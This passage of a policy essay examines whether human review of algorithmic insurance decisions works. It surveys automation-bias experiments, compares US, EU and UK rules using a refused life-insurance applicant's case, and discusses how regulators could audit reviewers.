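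This answers the first objection better than the second. A vendor could run its test with rested volunteers who know they are being watched, and the result would be weak evidence of how an underwriter performs near the end of 100 files. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address. Because testing the software alone leaves out the underwriter, the two have to be tested together where the underwriter works, and the test may need repeating when the workload changes.

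Only the insurer can run that second kind of test, for instance by adding files with known errors to the underwriter's normal queue. Article 26 gives the insurer some reason to do so, since it requires the insurer to assign oversight to people who are competent and supported. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a share of errors that a reviewer must catch, so an insurer whose underwriters missed four out of five errors would not automatically be in breach.

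## What experiments show about human reviewers

Wrong suggestions from an algorithm can make human reviewers much less accurate. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors' reasoning, reports that wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. For the most experienced group, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

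Rules that rely on human reviewers depend on their ability to notice and correct errors. But reviewers may miss an error, notice it and let it stand, or change a correct result. These failures need different remedies. For example, better evidence could help reviewers who miss errors, but not those who are afraid to correct them.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which underwriters or claims handlers review an algorithm's output. The evidence comes mainly from studies of doctors, recruiters and bank staff, plus one small survey of underwriters.

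### Green's critique

The best-known argument against relying on human reviewers comes from Ben Green (2021, revised 2022), who examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and his evidence included US judges who did harm by overriding algorithms. He also argued that the policies let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for harm, because they can always blame the human reviewer.

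Green proposed "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the justification was approved democratically. The equivalent first step for an insurer would be to prove that its underwriters catch mistakes in a vendor's score before it counts their review as a safeguard.

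Experiments since then support much of his pessimism but also show that reviewers don't simply defer to software. Some ignore good advice, and some improve considerably with AI.

### Missing errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

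Doctors with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that consulting ChatGPT was voluntary and that about 70% of participants did so.

The averages include the three cases with sound advice, so if the planted errors affected only the other three, scores on those fell by about 28 points. The doctors also had 12.5 minutes per case, nearly 19 times as long as the refused applicant's underwriter spends on a file.

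The trial does not show how many doctors noticed an error but followed the advice anyway, though they had little reason to do so. It also did not measure how often doctors rejected correct advice. Because every participant had access to ChatGPT, the trial cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) suggests one way recommendations mislead people. It separates a person's ability to tell cases apart from her threshold, the amount of evidence she needs before saying yes. People who saw a recommendation lowered their threshold but did not become better at telling cases apart. If underwriters behave the same way, a recommendation to refuse would lead them to refuse on weaker evidence without helping them see which applicants to refuse.

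### Knowing about a problem and letting it stand

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that they knew could discriminate. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers against the clock, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained models on the results to predict how well an applicant would perform.

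In the summer of 2023, 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals chose between the applicants in each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. About a third decided without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

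Professionals using the generic AI did not have to detect its bias, and they followed it as readily as others followed the fair AI. Professionals without AI favoured women, whereas those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians.

In later interviews and workshops with 13 participants, professionals said they represented their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. Reviewers' failure to act therefore seems to depend partly on their organisation, which makes naviHealth's alleged 1% target for staff more worrying.

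The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes a newer American experiment with broadly similar results. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, two of them white and two of another race. When the AI's recommendations favoured one race, participants tended to favour it too.

The closest evidence from insurance comes from *The Cognitive and Emotional Reactions of Commercial Casualty Insurance Underwriters* (Larzelere, 2021), a survey of 46 underwriters who mostly handled businesses' liability insurance. Of the 28 who worked with predictive models, 27 could override the model at least sometimes, but 24 had used a result they disagreed with.

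Their reasons included company guidelines that required the result and too little confidence to override it. Some did not feel strongly enough to ask for approval. Sixteen of the 24 felt frustrated afterwards. Seven of the 28 said they now did less underwriting because they expected to have to follow the model anyway.

The survey is weak evidence of how often underwriters let errors stand, because Larzelere recruited participants from his own contacts and an underwriter who disagrees with a model may be the one who is wrong. But it does show that underwriters can have the power to overrule a model and still face pressure not to use it. Of the 28 underwriters, 27 had that power, and a regulator who asked only about authority would not have learned about the pressure.

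### Changing correct results

Reviewers can also do harm by disagreeing with the AI. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals chose between two applicants whom an AI had graded. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, so many of their overrides must have been mistakes.

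The fair AI removed the professionals' preference for women but not their bias over nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants partly overrode the AI to suit their own preferences. At an insurer with a high override rate, underwriters could likewise be replacing sound scores with their own prejudiced judgments.

In the car-loan experiment reported in *Rise of the Machines*, a lender's algorithm produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than the lender's human underwriters. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did much worse on risky and complex ones, which casts doubt on the common assumption that people add the most in difficult cases. The gap was also wider where employees' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

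Many insurers let software approve the easy applications and send the rest to an underwriter. The car-loan experiment compared human underwriting with algorithmic underwriting and did not test people reviewing the algorithm's decisions, so it does not show that this practice is a mistake. Profit is also a poor measure of whether a refusal was fair. However, an insurer should not assume that its underwriters judge difficult files better than its software does just because the files are difficult.

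### When people and AI did better together

The best evidence that a reviewer can benefit from AI comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions. They answered each question alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

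The physicians still made both kinds of mistake with the AI's advice. In 171 cases the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right, but the physician kept the wrong answer in 61. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the physician gave up the correct answer in 17. Those 17 cases are especially relevant to human review because the reviewer started with the right answer and abandoned it.

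The physicians and the AI together may also have been less accurate than the AI alone. The published percentages imply that the AI was right on about 87.5% of the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the sources.

Trials of doctors using general chatbots had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials, published from 2024 to 2026, in which doctors using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the figures for the first trial, which had 50 physicians. Physicians with a language model scored 76% and those without one 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

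The strongest evidence that a person and AI together do better than AI alone comes from a field experiment with a large European savings bank. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), customers received investment advice either from AI alone or from AI with a human banker who had the final say. The banker did not reduce the quality of the advice. Customers were more likely to follow the joint advice, especially on riskier investments, and did better as a result. The benefit came from customers' willingness to follow the advice, not from the banker correcting the AI's errors. It probably would not apply to insurance refusals, because applicants cannot choose whether to follow them.

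Deferring to AI can also be fairly safe when the AI is accurate. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 of 5,264 readings by pathologists, and more readings improved than worsened.

Accuracy rose at every level of the AI's confidence. The AI was wrong in 120 readings, and the researchers attributed 12 of the 32 losses to a pathologist adopting its error. That is one in ten of the AI's errors, a far lower rate than among the radiologists reading mammograms, but adopted errors were rare mostly because the AI was right nearly 98% of the time.

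Evidence from everyday work is also more encouraging than the planted-error experiments. Staff who screened calls to a child-protection hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In the clinic trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who did not. This is evidence that the doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale, but they may have ignored them instead of checking them.

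People may add the most when they know something the software does not. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that giving radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them information about the patient's context did. An underwriter who calls the applicant or orders his medical records has this kind of advantage, but the underwriter in the refused applicant's case does not.

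### Explanations as a remedy

How explanations affect reviewers depends on their format, though regulators often expect them to help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of AI output.

| What the radiologist saw | AI's own accuracy | Gain over radiologists without AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
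|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points, possibly chance | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first choice | 2.5 points, possibly chance | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the AI's explanation was correct. Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, but radiologists who saw it followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. Part of its advantage may have come from the AI's advice being more accurate in that version. When the researchers kept only the cases that all three versions of the advice got right or all three got wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage.

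Cited sources can also mislead reviewers. The dermatology physicians kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a cited source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. Chanda and colleagues did not assign these judgments about support at random, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment in which visual explanations did not protect clinicians from a systematically biased AI.

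An explanation that a court record had lowered the refused applicant's score by 80 points might therefore prompt the underwriter to compare the dates of birth, or it might make the refusal look better supported than it was.

### Withholding the verdict and judging first

Showing people the evidence without the AI's conclusion has worked better. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of AI help for people checking facts. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict together with its confidence, or with its evidence and reasoning, did worse than people without help. People who saw only evidence or search results did no worse. Showing two contrasting AI arguments also seemed to reduce over-reliance on the AI.

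Dividing a question into smaller parts may help human reviewers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the AI's suggestions helped people on the questions it got right but did not meaningfully help on those it got wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers.

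An insurer could use this approach by asking an underwriter, before she sees the score, whether the court record belongs to the applicant. That would take little time and target the mistake in his file, but it would not help with errors that nobody had thought to ask about.

Asking reviewers to decide before they see any AI output is a broader version of the same idea. The dermatology physicians all did this, and they still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when the AI disagreed. The study had no group that saw the AI first, so it cannot show whether deciding first helped. In the 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* describes, doctors who used AI did better than those with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Deciding first looks useful but is not enough by itself.

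### Training, incentives and time

In the Pakistani trial, wrong advice could still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it does not show whether the training helped. Experience helped in the mammogram study. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

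Paying people for good outcomes did not solve the problem either. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment earned more when they chose better applicants, but they chose no better with AI than without it. They did not learn how their choices had turned out, and they complained about this in the interviews. Incentives are unlikely to improve people's judgment if they never find out when they were wrong.

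None of these experiments tested whether reviewers do better when they must justify their decisions to someone else, and none randomly gave some reviewers more time. In one of the trials in *AI Consilium*, doctors with a language model scored higher on decisions about patient care but also took longer, which is indirect evidence that careful use of AI takes time. An insurer that adopts AI to shorten reviews may lose that improvement in decisions.

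### How far the results apply to insurers

The medical studies are most relevant to clinicians who review health claims, since the study participants also judged a patient's condition from a file. But those participants looked at the cases, so the studies offer little evidence about a process such as PxDx, in which doctors allegedly did not. The doctors in the studies also had no employer that would save money if they denied care.

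Life insurance underwriting is closer to the Joint Research Centre's experiment, in which professionals compared applicants using a few characteristics and a grade. Those professionals often ignored the AI, whereas the refused applicant's underwriter follows the score 99 times in 100. The underwriter may do so because her employer expects it, because she has good reason to trust the score or because she has almost no other information, and an experiment in another industry can't show which.

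Errors may also be rarer in insurance than in these experiments. Researchers planted errors in half of the recommendations given to one group of Pakistani doctors and in 30% of the later mammogram suggestions, while a good insurance score might be wrong only a few times in 100. Fewer errors mean less harm in total, but an underwriter who has just confirmed 50 sound recommendations may be less alert to the next mistake. She also works faster than the participants in most of these studies and gets no feedback on her refusals. For these reasons, she could well catch a smaller share of errors than they did.

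Insurance pricing is furthest from what these researchers tested, because they studied people judging individual cases, not pricing formulas. Evidence that radiologists overlook wrong suggestions is therefore a poor guide to whether an actuary would notice that a pricing model overcharges one group.

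## How the rules compare on the same refused applicant

An experiment can't settle whether the underwriter who refused the applicant deferred to the score or agreed with it, so a regulator would have to judge her by the file. It contains a score of 560 against a threshold of 600, a one-line reason, a 40-second review, the word "confirmed" and a court record that belongs to a man other than the applicant. The outcome depends heavily on which rule the regulator applies.

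### Verdicts on the 40-second review

The human review would pass under the NAIC bulletin, because "the extent to which humans are involved" is only one factor in deciding how strong the insurer's controls should be. The refusal is easier to challenge than the review because it was based on a false record, and the NAIC reads existing law as forbidding "inaccurate" or "arbitrary" decisions. A state insurance department could act on that ground without proving anything about the underwriter.

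The insurer would probably pass in Colorado too. Regulation 10-1-1, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Governance and Risk Management Framework Requirements*, does not require a reviewer for life insurance. Insurers need policies to ensure that external data is "credible, relevant, and appropriate", but one misattached record would not prove that the policies are deficient. The insurer's greatest risk is the phrase "meaningful action", because if the applicant asks about the data and learns only that external data counted against him, he can't do much with the answer.

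California's SB 1120 does not apply, because nobody decided a question of medical necessity.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives the applicant his best case, which depends on whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. National decisions collected in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) make a 40-second review look weak. In 2021 the Portuguese data protection authority examined software that watched students during exams and scored how likely they were to be cheating. The university argued that professors made the final decision. The authority disagreed because professors had no guidance on interpreting the scores and could end up routinely validating them. The underwriter is in much the same position.

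The insurer would rather cite the Spanish authority's decision on CaixaBank, also from 2021. The authority found that Article 22 did not apply because the bank's employees used independent judgment when they made credit and pricing decisions from customer profiles. The insurer would need evidence that its underwriter did the same.

Mike favours a test from the legal scholar Sarra, under which the company must prove that a person intervened in the individual decision in a way that would have altered the outcome. Taken literally, this would make a decision solely automated whenever the underwriter agreed with the software, even if she had read the whole medical record. The test makes more sense if it requires only that the review could have changed the outcome. The insurer that refused the applicant would struggle to prove even that, because nothing on the underwriter's screen could have revealed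 the mistake.

UK law probably gives the same result under its test of "meaningful human involvement". Under the ICO's criteria, the underwriter has the authority and discretion to change the outcome, but not the competence, because she doesn't understand the score. The refusal would be unlawful if it also used the applicant's medical history without meeting the UK conditions on health data.

Once the high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act start in December 2027, whether the review complies will depend on the reviewer's competence, training and support. The insurer would probably fail on training and support. However, because it already uses this score, the duties may not apply until the system's design changes significantly.

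### Requirements for the reviewer

In the table, "binding" means a company breaks the law if it ignores the requirement. "Advisory" covers guidance and recommendations, and "silent" means the rule sets no requirement on that point for human reviewers.

| Rule | Trigger | When the person acts | Competence | Information | Minimum time | Authority | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC bulletin | Advisory: AI makes or supports a regulated decision | Silent | Advisory: staff training | Silent | Silent | Silent | Advisory: governance documents |
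| Colorado Regulation 10-1-1 (life and car) | Binding: use of external consumer data | Silent | Binding: staff training | Silent | Silent | Silent | Binding: governance documents |
| California SB 1120 | Binding: denial, delay or change of care on medical grounds | Binding: before the denial | Binding: licence and clinical competence | Binding: doctor's recommendation, history and circumstances | Silent | Binding: the clinician decides | Binding: reasons and the clinician's name |
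| Article 22 GDPR | Binding: solely automated decision with a significant effect | Binding: afterwards, on request | Advisory: competence to change the decision | Advisory: all relevant data | Silent | Advisory: power to change the decision | Binding: proof of compliance |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Binding: significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Binding: afterwards, on request | Advisory: training in the system | Advisory: relevant data and factors | Silent | Advisory: discretion to alter the decision | Binding: proof of compliance. Advisory: how the person took part |
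| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Binding: use of a high-risk system | Binding: able to intervene during use | Binding: competence and training | Binding: means to interpret the output | Silent | Binding: power to override | Binding: system logs |
| EIOPA opinion | Advisory: AI outside the Act's high-risk list | Silent | Advisory: training for the role | Silent | Silent | Silent | Advisory: data and model records |

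None of these rules sets a minimum time, although the 40 seconds is probably what most people would object to first.

In the two data protection rows, the binding cells on timing describe what happens after software has decided alone, when the applicant can ask for a person to intervene. Most of the advisory cells in those rows describe a reviewer whose involvement in the decision would mean that the rule would not apply. California requires a clinician to make each decision, while the AI Act requires people who are able to step in, although its row looks almost as strict.

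### Changing one fact at a time

If the insurer removed the underwriter and let software refuse everyone who scores below 600, Colorado's rules would apply as before. Under the NAIC bulletin, the insurer should strengthen its controls. The AI Act would allow the change if competent people monitored the system and could reverse its decisions.

Under Article 22, the refusal is now clearly automated, and the managers' choice of threshold doesn't count as human involvement in it. Mike recounts that in 2021 the Italian authority rejected a similar argument from Foodinho, a delivery company whose employees had set its system's parameters by hand. The insurer would need to rely on one of the article's exceptions. If it relied on contract or consent, the applicant would have the right to human intervention.

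The regulators may disagree about very simple rules. In 2019 Finland's data protection ombudsman applied Article 22 to a lender that excluded applicants by age alone. The ICO's draft guidance says that a system that only applies a simple rule that a person has set is not making its own decision, and gives the example of a shop that accepts certain payment cards. The new articles might therefore not cover a UK insurer that turned away everyone over 75, but Article 22 would cover a Finnish insurer that did the same. A score of 560 is an evaluation of a person, so both regulators should treat it as a decision.

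Now suppose the underwriter ignores the score, orders the medical records, notices that the court record belongs to someone else, and refuses the application two hours later because of a serious heart condition. This is the best review the applicant could reasonably expect, but it takes the refusal outside Article 22 and its UK counterpart, so he loses the right to have a person reconsider it. The insurer still has its other data protection duties, such as telling customers enough about their profiles. The Spanish authority fined CaixaBank €6 million, partly for failing to do this.

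In Colorado, the insurer's duties stay the same because it still uses external data. Its duties under the AI Act also remain in full, as does the applicant's right to an explanation. According to Mike, Sarra sees a conflict here. A company that follows the AI Act's oversight rules may take its decisions outside Article 22, leaving people with a right to an explanation in place of stronger rights to contest the decision. But the conflict arises only if the company oversees decisions by reviewing individual files. A team that watches refusal rates on a dashboard can satisfy the AI Act without making any single refusal less automated.

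If a person reviews the file *only on appeal*, the original refusal remains solely automated. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose software sets credit limits and whose staff look at a case only if the customer challenges it. It finds no meaningful human involvement there. The arrangement can still be lawful in the EU and the UK, because human intervention is one of the required safeguards. A life insurer would first have to meet the conditions on health data. In Colorado, the insurer can use its existing complaints procedure but does not have to reopen the application. SB 1120 would forbid this arrangement for denials of care on medical grounds, because a clinician must make the initial decision.

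The insurer's habit of almost always following the vendor's score matters mainly under data protection law. In SCHUFA, the CJEU held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The court considered the bank's behaviour under the last condition. The score was automated whatever the bank's employees did, and it affected the consumer significantly because the bank drew strongly on it.

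Under the CJEU's reasoning in SCHUFA, the underwriter can reduce the influence of the vendor's score on the decision, although the score itself remains automated. If she overruled 30 of every 100 recommendations after reading the files, the score might no longer play the "determining role" that the CJEU described, and Article 22 could cease to apply to the vendor. UK courts can take SCHUFA into account but don't have to follow it. In the United States, the NAIC lists reliance on third parties as a reason to consider stronger controls. Colorado holds the insurer responsible, although a vendor that wants to keep its method from its customer can send documents directly to the Division.

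The outcome changes most when the life insurance application is replaced with a request for medical treatment. If software recommends denying surgery to a patient in California and the same underwriter confirms the denial, the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) makes the denial unlawful however long she spends on it, because only a licensed and competent professional may decide medical necessity. If a surgeon reviewed the request instead and spent 40 seconds on it, the question would be whether the surgeon had considered the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's circumstances in that time.

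The California Department of Insurance's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), adds that federal rules require many health insurers to keep looking for discrimination in such tools and to reduce it. In Colorado, Regulation 10-1-1 would require a clinician to be "ultimately responsible" if external data informed the denial. A 40-second signature might satisfy that requirement.

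In Europe, the same change weakens the protection. A private insurer's decision on a claim is not high-risk under the AI Act, so the Act's duty of human oversight no longer applies. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies, and the patient could more easily show a legal effect because he already has a contract.

### How much review an insurer has reason to pay for

Without any rule, an insurer would probably buy too little review. Suppose an underwriter costs €60 an hour and needs half an hour to examine a file properly. If five of every 100 recommended refusals are mistakes and she finds them all, the insurer pays €3,000 to find five good customers, or €600 each. It would choose to do this only if it expected to earn more than €600 from each policy. The applicant's family could lose far more if he died without cover. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact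 assessment, makes the general point that the costs of automated mistakes often fall on individuals rather than on the organisations that use the systems.

Article 22 changes this calculation, though not always for the better. If the software recommends 10,000 refusals a year, the insurer has three main options:

- An underwriter confirms each refusal in 40 seconds, for about €6,700 a year.
- An underwriter spends half an hour on each file, for €300,000.
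- Software refuses applicants alone, and an underwriter spends half an hour on the 5% who appeal, for €15,000.

Suppose using a nominal reviewer to avoid Article 22 would cost the insurer €5 million if an authority caught it. A nominal reviewer saves about €8,300 compared with open automation and appeals, so using one is worth the risk only if the yearly chance of being caught is below about 1 in 600. Compared with a proper review of every file, the saving is about €293,000, which raises that threshold to about 6%.

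These invented figures leave out the cost of explaining decisions, but they suggest which insurers have the most reason to use nominal review. An insurer that can lawfully automate has little reason to pretend that a person decides. The incentive is stronger when an insurer can't automate because its refusals use health data and it lacks valid consent, since nominal review costs less than real review. Many life and health insurers are in this position, and their mistakes are among the most harmful. Penalties can also be far higher than €5 million. The Dutch authority fined Uber nearly €825 million, though Uber said it would appeal and the authority found no human involvement at all in that case.

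The UK reform removes much of the temptation for car insurers because it gives them the cheaper lawful option. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO describing the new system as "a right of challenge with safeguards". Life insurers gain much less because of restrictions on health data.

Some evidence suggests that companies prefer to describe their decisions as human. In 2024, only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported automated decision-making. In its impact assessment, the ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead. The ICO infers that people are often still involved, which may be right. In a government survey, 67% of organisations using AI reported significant checking of its outputs, but companies have a legal reason to give that answer.

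Insurance Europe (2026), the insurers' trade association, said that inconsistent interpretations of the GDPR's rules on automated decisions had created legal uncertainty for consumers and providers. It was answering a campaign group's report on corporate lobbying, so it had an interest in presenting its requests as clarification. But the complaint is fair, because an insurer trying to comply can't look up how many minutes of review or how many overrides would be enough. The vagueness also helps insurers that want to do as little as possible, since they can argue that their reviewer is just good enough.

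The NAIC bulletin also gives insurers an incentive to employ a nominal reviewer, though a weaker one. An American insurer with the same workload would pay her about $6,700 at $60 an hour. If examiners accepted one test of the score a year instead of four because she was there, and each test cost $20,000, the insurer would save $60,000 in testing. Colorado gives life and car insurers no such incentive because their duties are the same with or without her, so they would do better to spend the money on documents and testing.

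Under the AI Act, an insurer gains nothing by adding a nominal reviewer, because doing so neither changes the system's classification nor ends the duty of oversight. The insurer has to pay for competent people either way. Its cheapest option is probably a small trained team that monitors the whole system, and the Act gives it little reason to have that team read individual files. For an EU life insurer, Article 22 of the GDPR would provide that reason. A real review of every refusal costs less to add once the insurer has trained its staff and obtained a screen that explains each score.

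Under the US health-claims laws, an insurer can't avoid human review by automating more, so it saves money by shortening each review, classifying denials as administrative or issuing fewer of them. The laws set no minimum review time, which makes shorter reviews attractive, and reviews could become as short as the 1.2 seconds per claim alleged against Cigna. But if regulators enforce the duty to consider the patient's circumstances, the insurer would pay many small bills rather than review them, and patients would benefit even without a doctor's review.

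## Whether human review can be audited

To enforce a duty to review, a regulator has to find out what reviewers do. It must answer three separate questions, which are whether the insurer has a procedure for human review, whether staff follow it, and whether it corrects errors. The insurer that refused the applicant has good answers to two of these questions.

| Question | Main evidence | The refused applicant's insurer |
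|---|---|---|
| Does a procedure exist? | Policies, training records, signed attestations | Yes, an underwriter confirms every recommended refusal |
| Do staff follow it? | Logs, time per file, notes in the file | Yes, her name and the time are on every file |
| Does it correct errors? | Planted errors, blind second review | Unknown |

### Policies, attestations and logs

Most of what regulators get from the NAIC's supplement and Colorado's attestations is policies and signed statements, which are easy to collect but weak evidence of what staff do. In Wisconsin, managers at the health insurer Molina attested that the company had dealt with the ten recommendations from an earlier audit. Examiners compared the attestations with supporting documents and found that Molina had not complied with two of the recommendations, according to the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *Notice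 of Adoption and Filing of Examination Report* (2026).

Someone has to read case files to learn whether staff follow a procedure. Wisconsin law requires a panel to investigate each grievance, and Molina had written procedures for handling them. But in 25 of the 53 grievance files examiners sampled, the company wrote in its letter that a specialist or another individual had reviewed the grievance instead of the panel. In 17 of 47 appeal files, the number of people at the panel meeting matched neither the number of voters nor the number given in the letter to the patient.

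Auditors can use computer logs to answer some of these questions for every file at once. Internal records of this kind showed how quickly Cigna denied claims using PxDx. "We literally click and submit," a former company doctor told ProPublica.

Auditors should ask for the spread of review times as well as the average. If an underwriter spends ten seconds on each of 90 files and five minutes on each of the other ten, her average is 39 seconds, although she has barely looked at most of the files. Auditors also need to know how long a proper review takes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software development, recommends giving reviewers more time than a competent person needs and comparing that allowance with the median review time. An insurer could time a few experienced underwriters on complete files. If they need ten minutes per file, a 40-second median is strong evidence that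 at least half the files aren't being reviewed properly. A ten-minute median is much weaker evidence that they are, because an underwriter can leave a file open without reading it.

### What market conduct examiners already do

State examiners routinely sample files. The Missouri Department of Commerce and Insurance's *Market Conduct Examination Report* (2025) on UnitedHealthcare Insurance Company describes three samples of 37 files, one each from utilization reviews done before, during and after treatment. Examiners checked whether the reviews were timely, whether the notices were complete and whether the company had applied its clinical guidelines properly.

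In five of the 111 files, the clinician who reviewed the denial did not have the specialty the case called for or a similar one. In 13 of the 37 reviews after treatment, the company had not given the patient and doctor its clinical reasons in writing. The examiners also criticised the company's supervision of the outside firms that did this work. Those firms handled 170,979 Missouri files in three years, and the company carried out six file reviews of the firms.

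Most of these findings are about procedure, but one is about whether a decision was right. A patient was five days into addiction treatment when a reviewing firm refused to cover more days in hospital. The examiners read the case notes and concluded that the request had met the company's own clinical criteria. Examiners can therefore check whether a reviewer's decision was right, at least when the insurer has written criteria to compare it with.

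Regulators' methods are better at finding widespread problems than occasional ones. Under the NAIC handbook that Missouri followed, examiners presume that an insurer has a general business practice of breaking the rules if its error rate exceeds 7% for claims or 10% for other practices. NCOIL's *Market Conduct Surveillance Model Law* (2025), a template from a national association of state legislators who work on insurance, likewise directs regulators to focus on general practices rather than "infrequent or unintentional random errors that do not cause consumer harm". This is a sensible way to use a small staff, but an insurer that wrongly refuses 5% of 10,000 applicants harms 500 people while staying below both benchmarks.

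Small samples are similarly limited because they can miss errors. If 5% of an insurer's denials are wrong, a random sample of 37 denials has about a 15% chance of containing none of the wrong ones. If 10% are wrong, the chance falls to about 2%.

Examinations are also slow. Missouri's examination covered decisions from 2018 to 2020, but the report came out in November 2025. By then, an insurer could have replaced both its software and its reviewers. Under NCOIL's model, regulators announce an examination at least 60 days before it starts. An insurer could use that time to have its reviewers spend longer on each file, though it could not change the timestamps on earlier files without falsifying records.

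Examiners could learn much more without a new kind of inspection. The Oregon Division of Financial Regulation distinguishes examination "by sample" from examination "by test", which covers every record. Reading every file is impractical, but a computer can calculate the review time and override rate for all of them in minutes. Examiners could then give part of their usual sample to an independent clinician or underwriter who does not know what the insurer decided. They could also ask for the results of any tests the insurer has run on its own reviewers. NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) records a comment on an early draft of the NAIC's questionnaire that called for end-to-end testing instead of checks on the model alone. An end-to-end test has to include any human reviewer in the process.

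### Enforcement and standards in 2025 and 2026

Recent enforcement has dealt mostly with procedures and outcomes. In January 2026, Aetna agreed to pay a $550,000 penalty in Pennsylvania after an examination that covered claims and utilization review, among other subjects. The consent order in the Pennsylvania Insurance Department's *Market Conduct Examination Report* (2025) also requires the company to report quarterly on the restitution it pays after reprocessing claims. In California, examiners reviewed 220 of State Farm's wildfire claims and found 398 violations in 114 of them, according to Joy Chen, a survivors' advocate quoted in Hey SoCal's *Insurance regulators allege State Farm mishandled wildfire claims*. She listed delays, underpayments and repeated changes of adjuster.

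The law firm Clark Hill treats a settlement by the car insurer GEICO as a signal to all insurers that use AI. The firm thinks regulators are unlikely to object to AI itself but will look for outcomes that are opaque, poorly communicated or procedurally unfair. Washington State amended its claims-handling rules, effective 18 October 2026. The legal blog Property Insurance Coverage Law summarizes the amended rules as meaning that "software is not an explanation" and that efficiency is no substitute for investigation. If insurers respond by recording what they investigated, auditors will have better files to examine.

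No published examination or enforcement case from these two years seems to have measured how often reviewers catch an algorithm's mistakes, and there is no settled standard for measuring it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts checklists, which take few resources but may miss ineffective oversight, with experiments that test whether overseers notice and correct errors. It suggests using experiments when a checklist gives no clear result. Until regulators have testable standards, almost any arrangement could pass, especially if companies can justify their choices afterwards.

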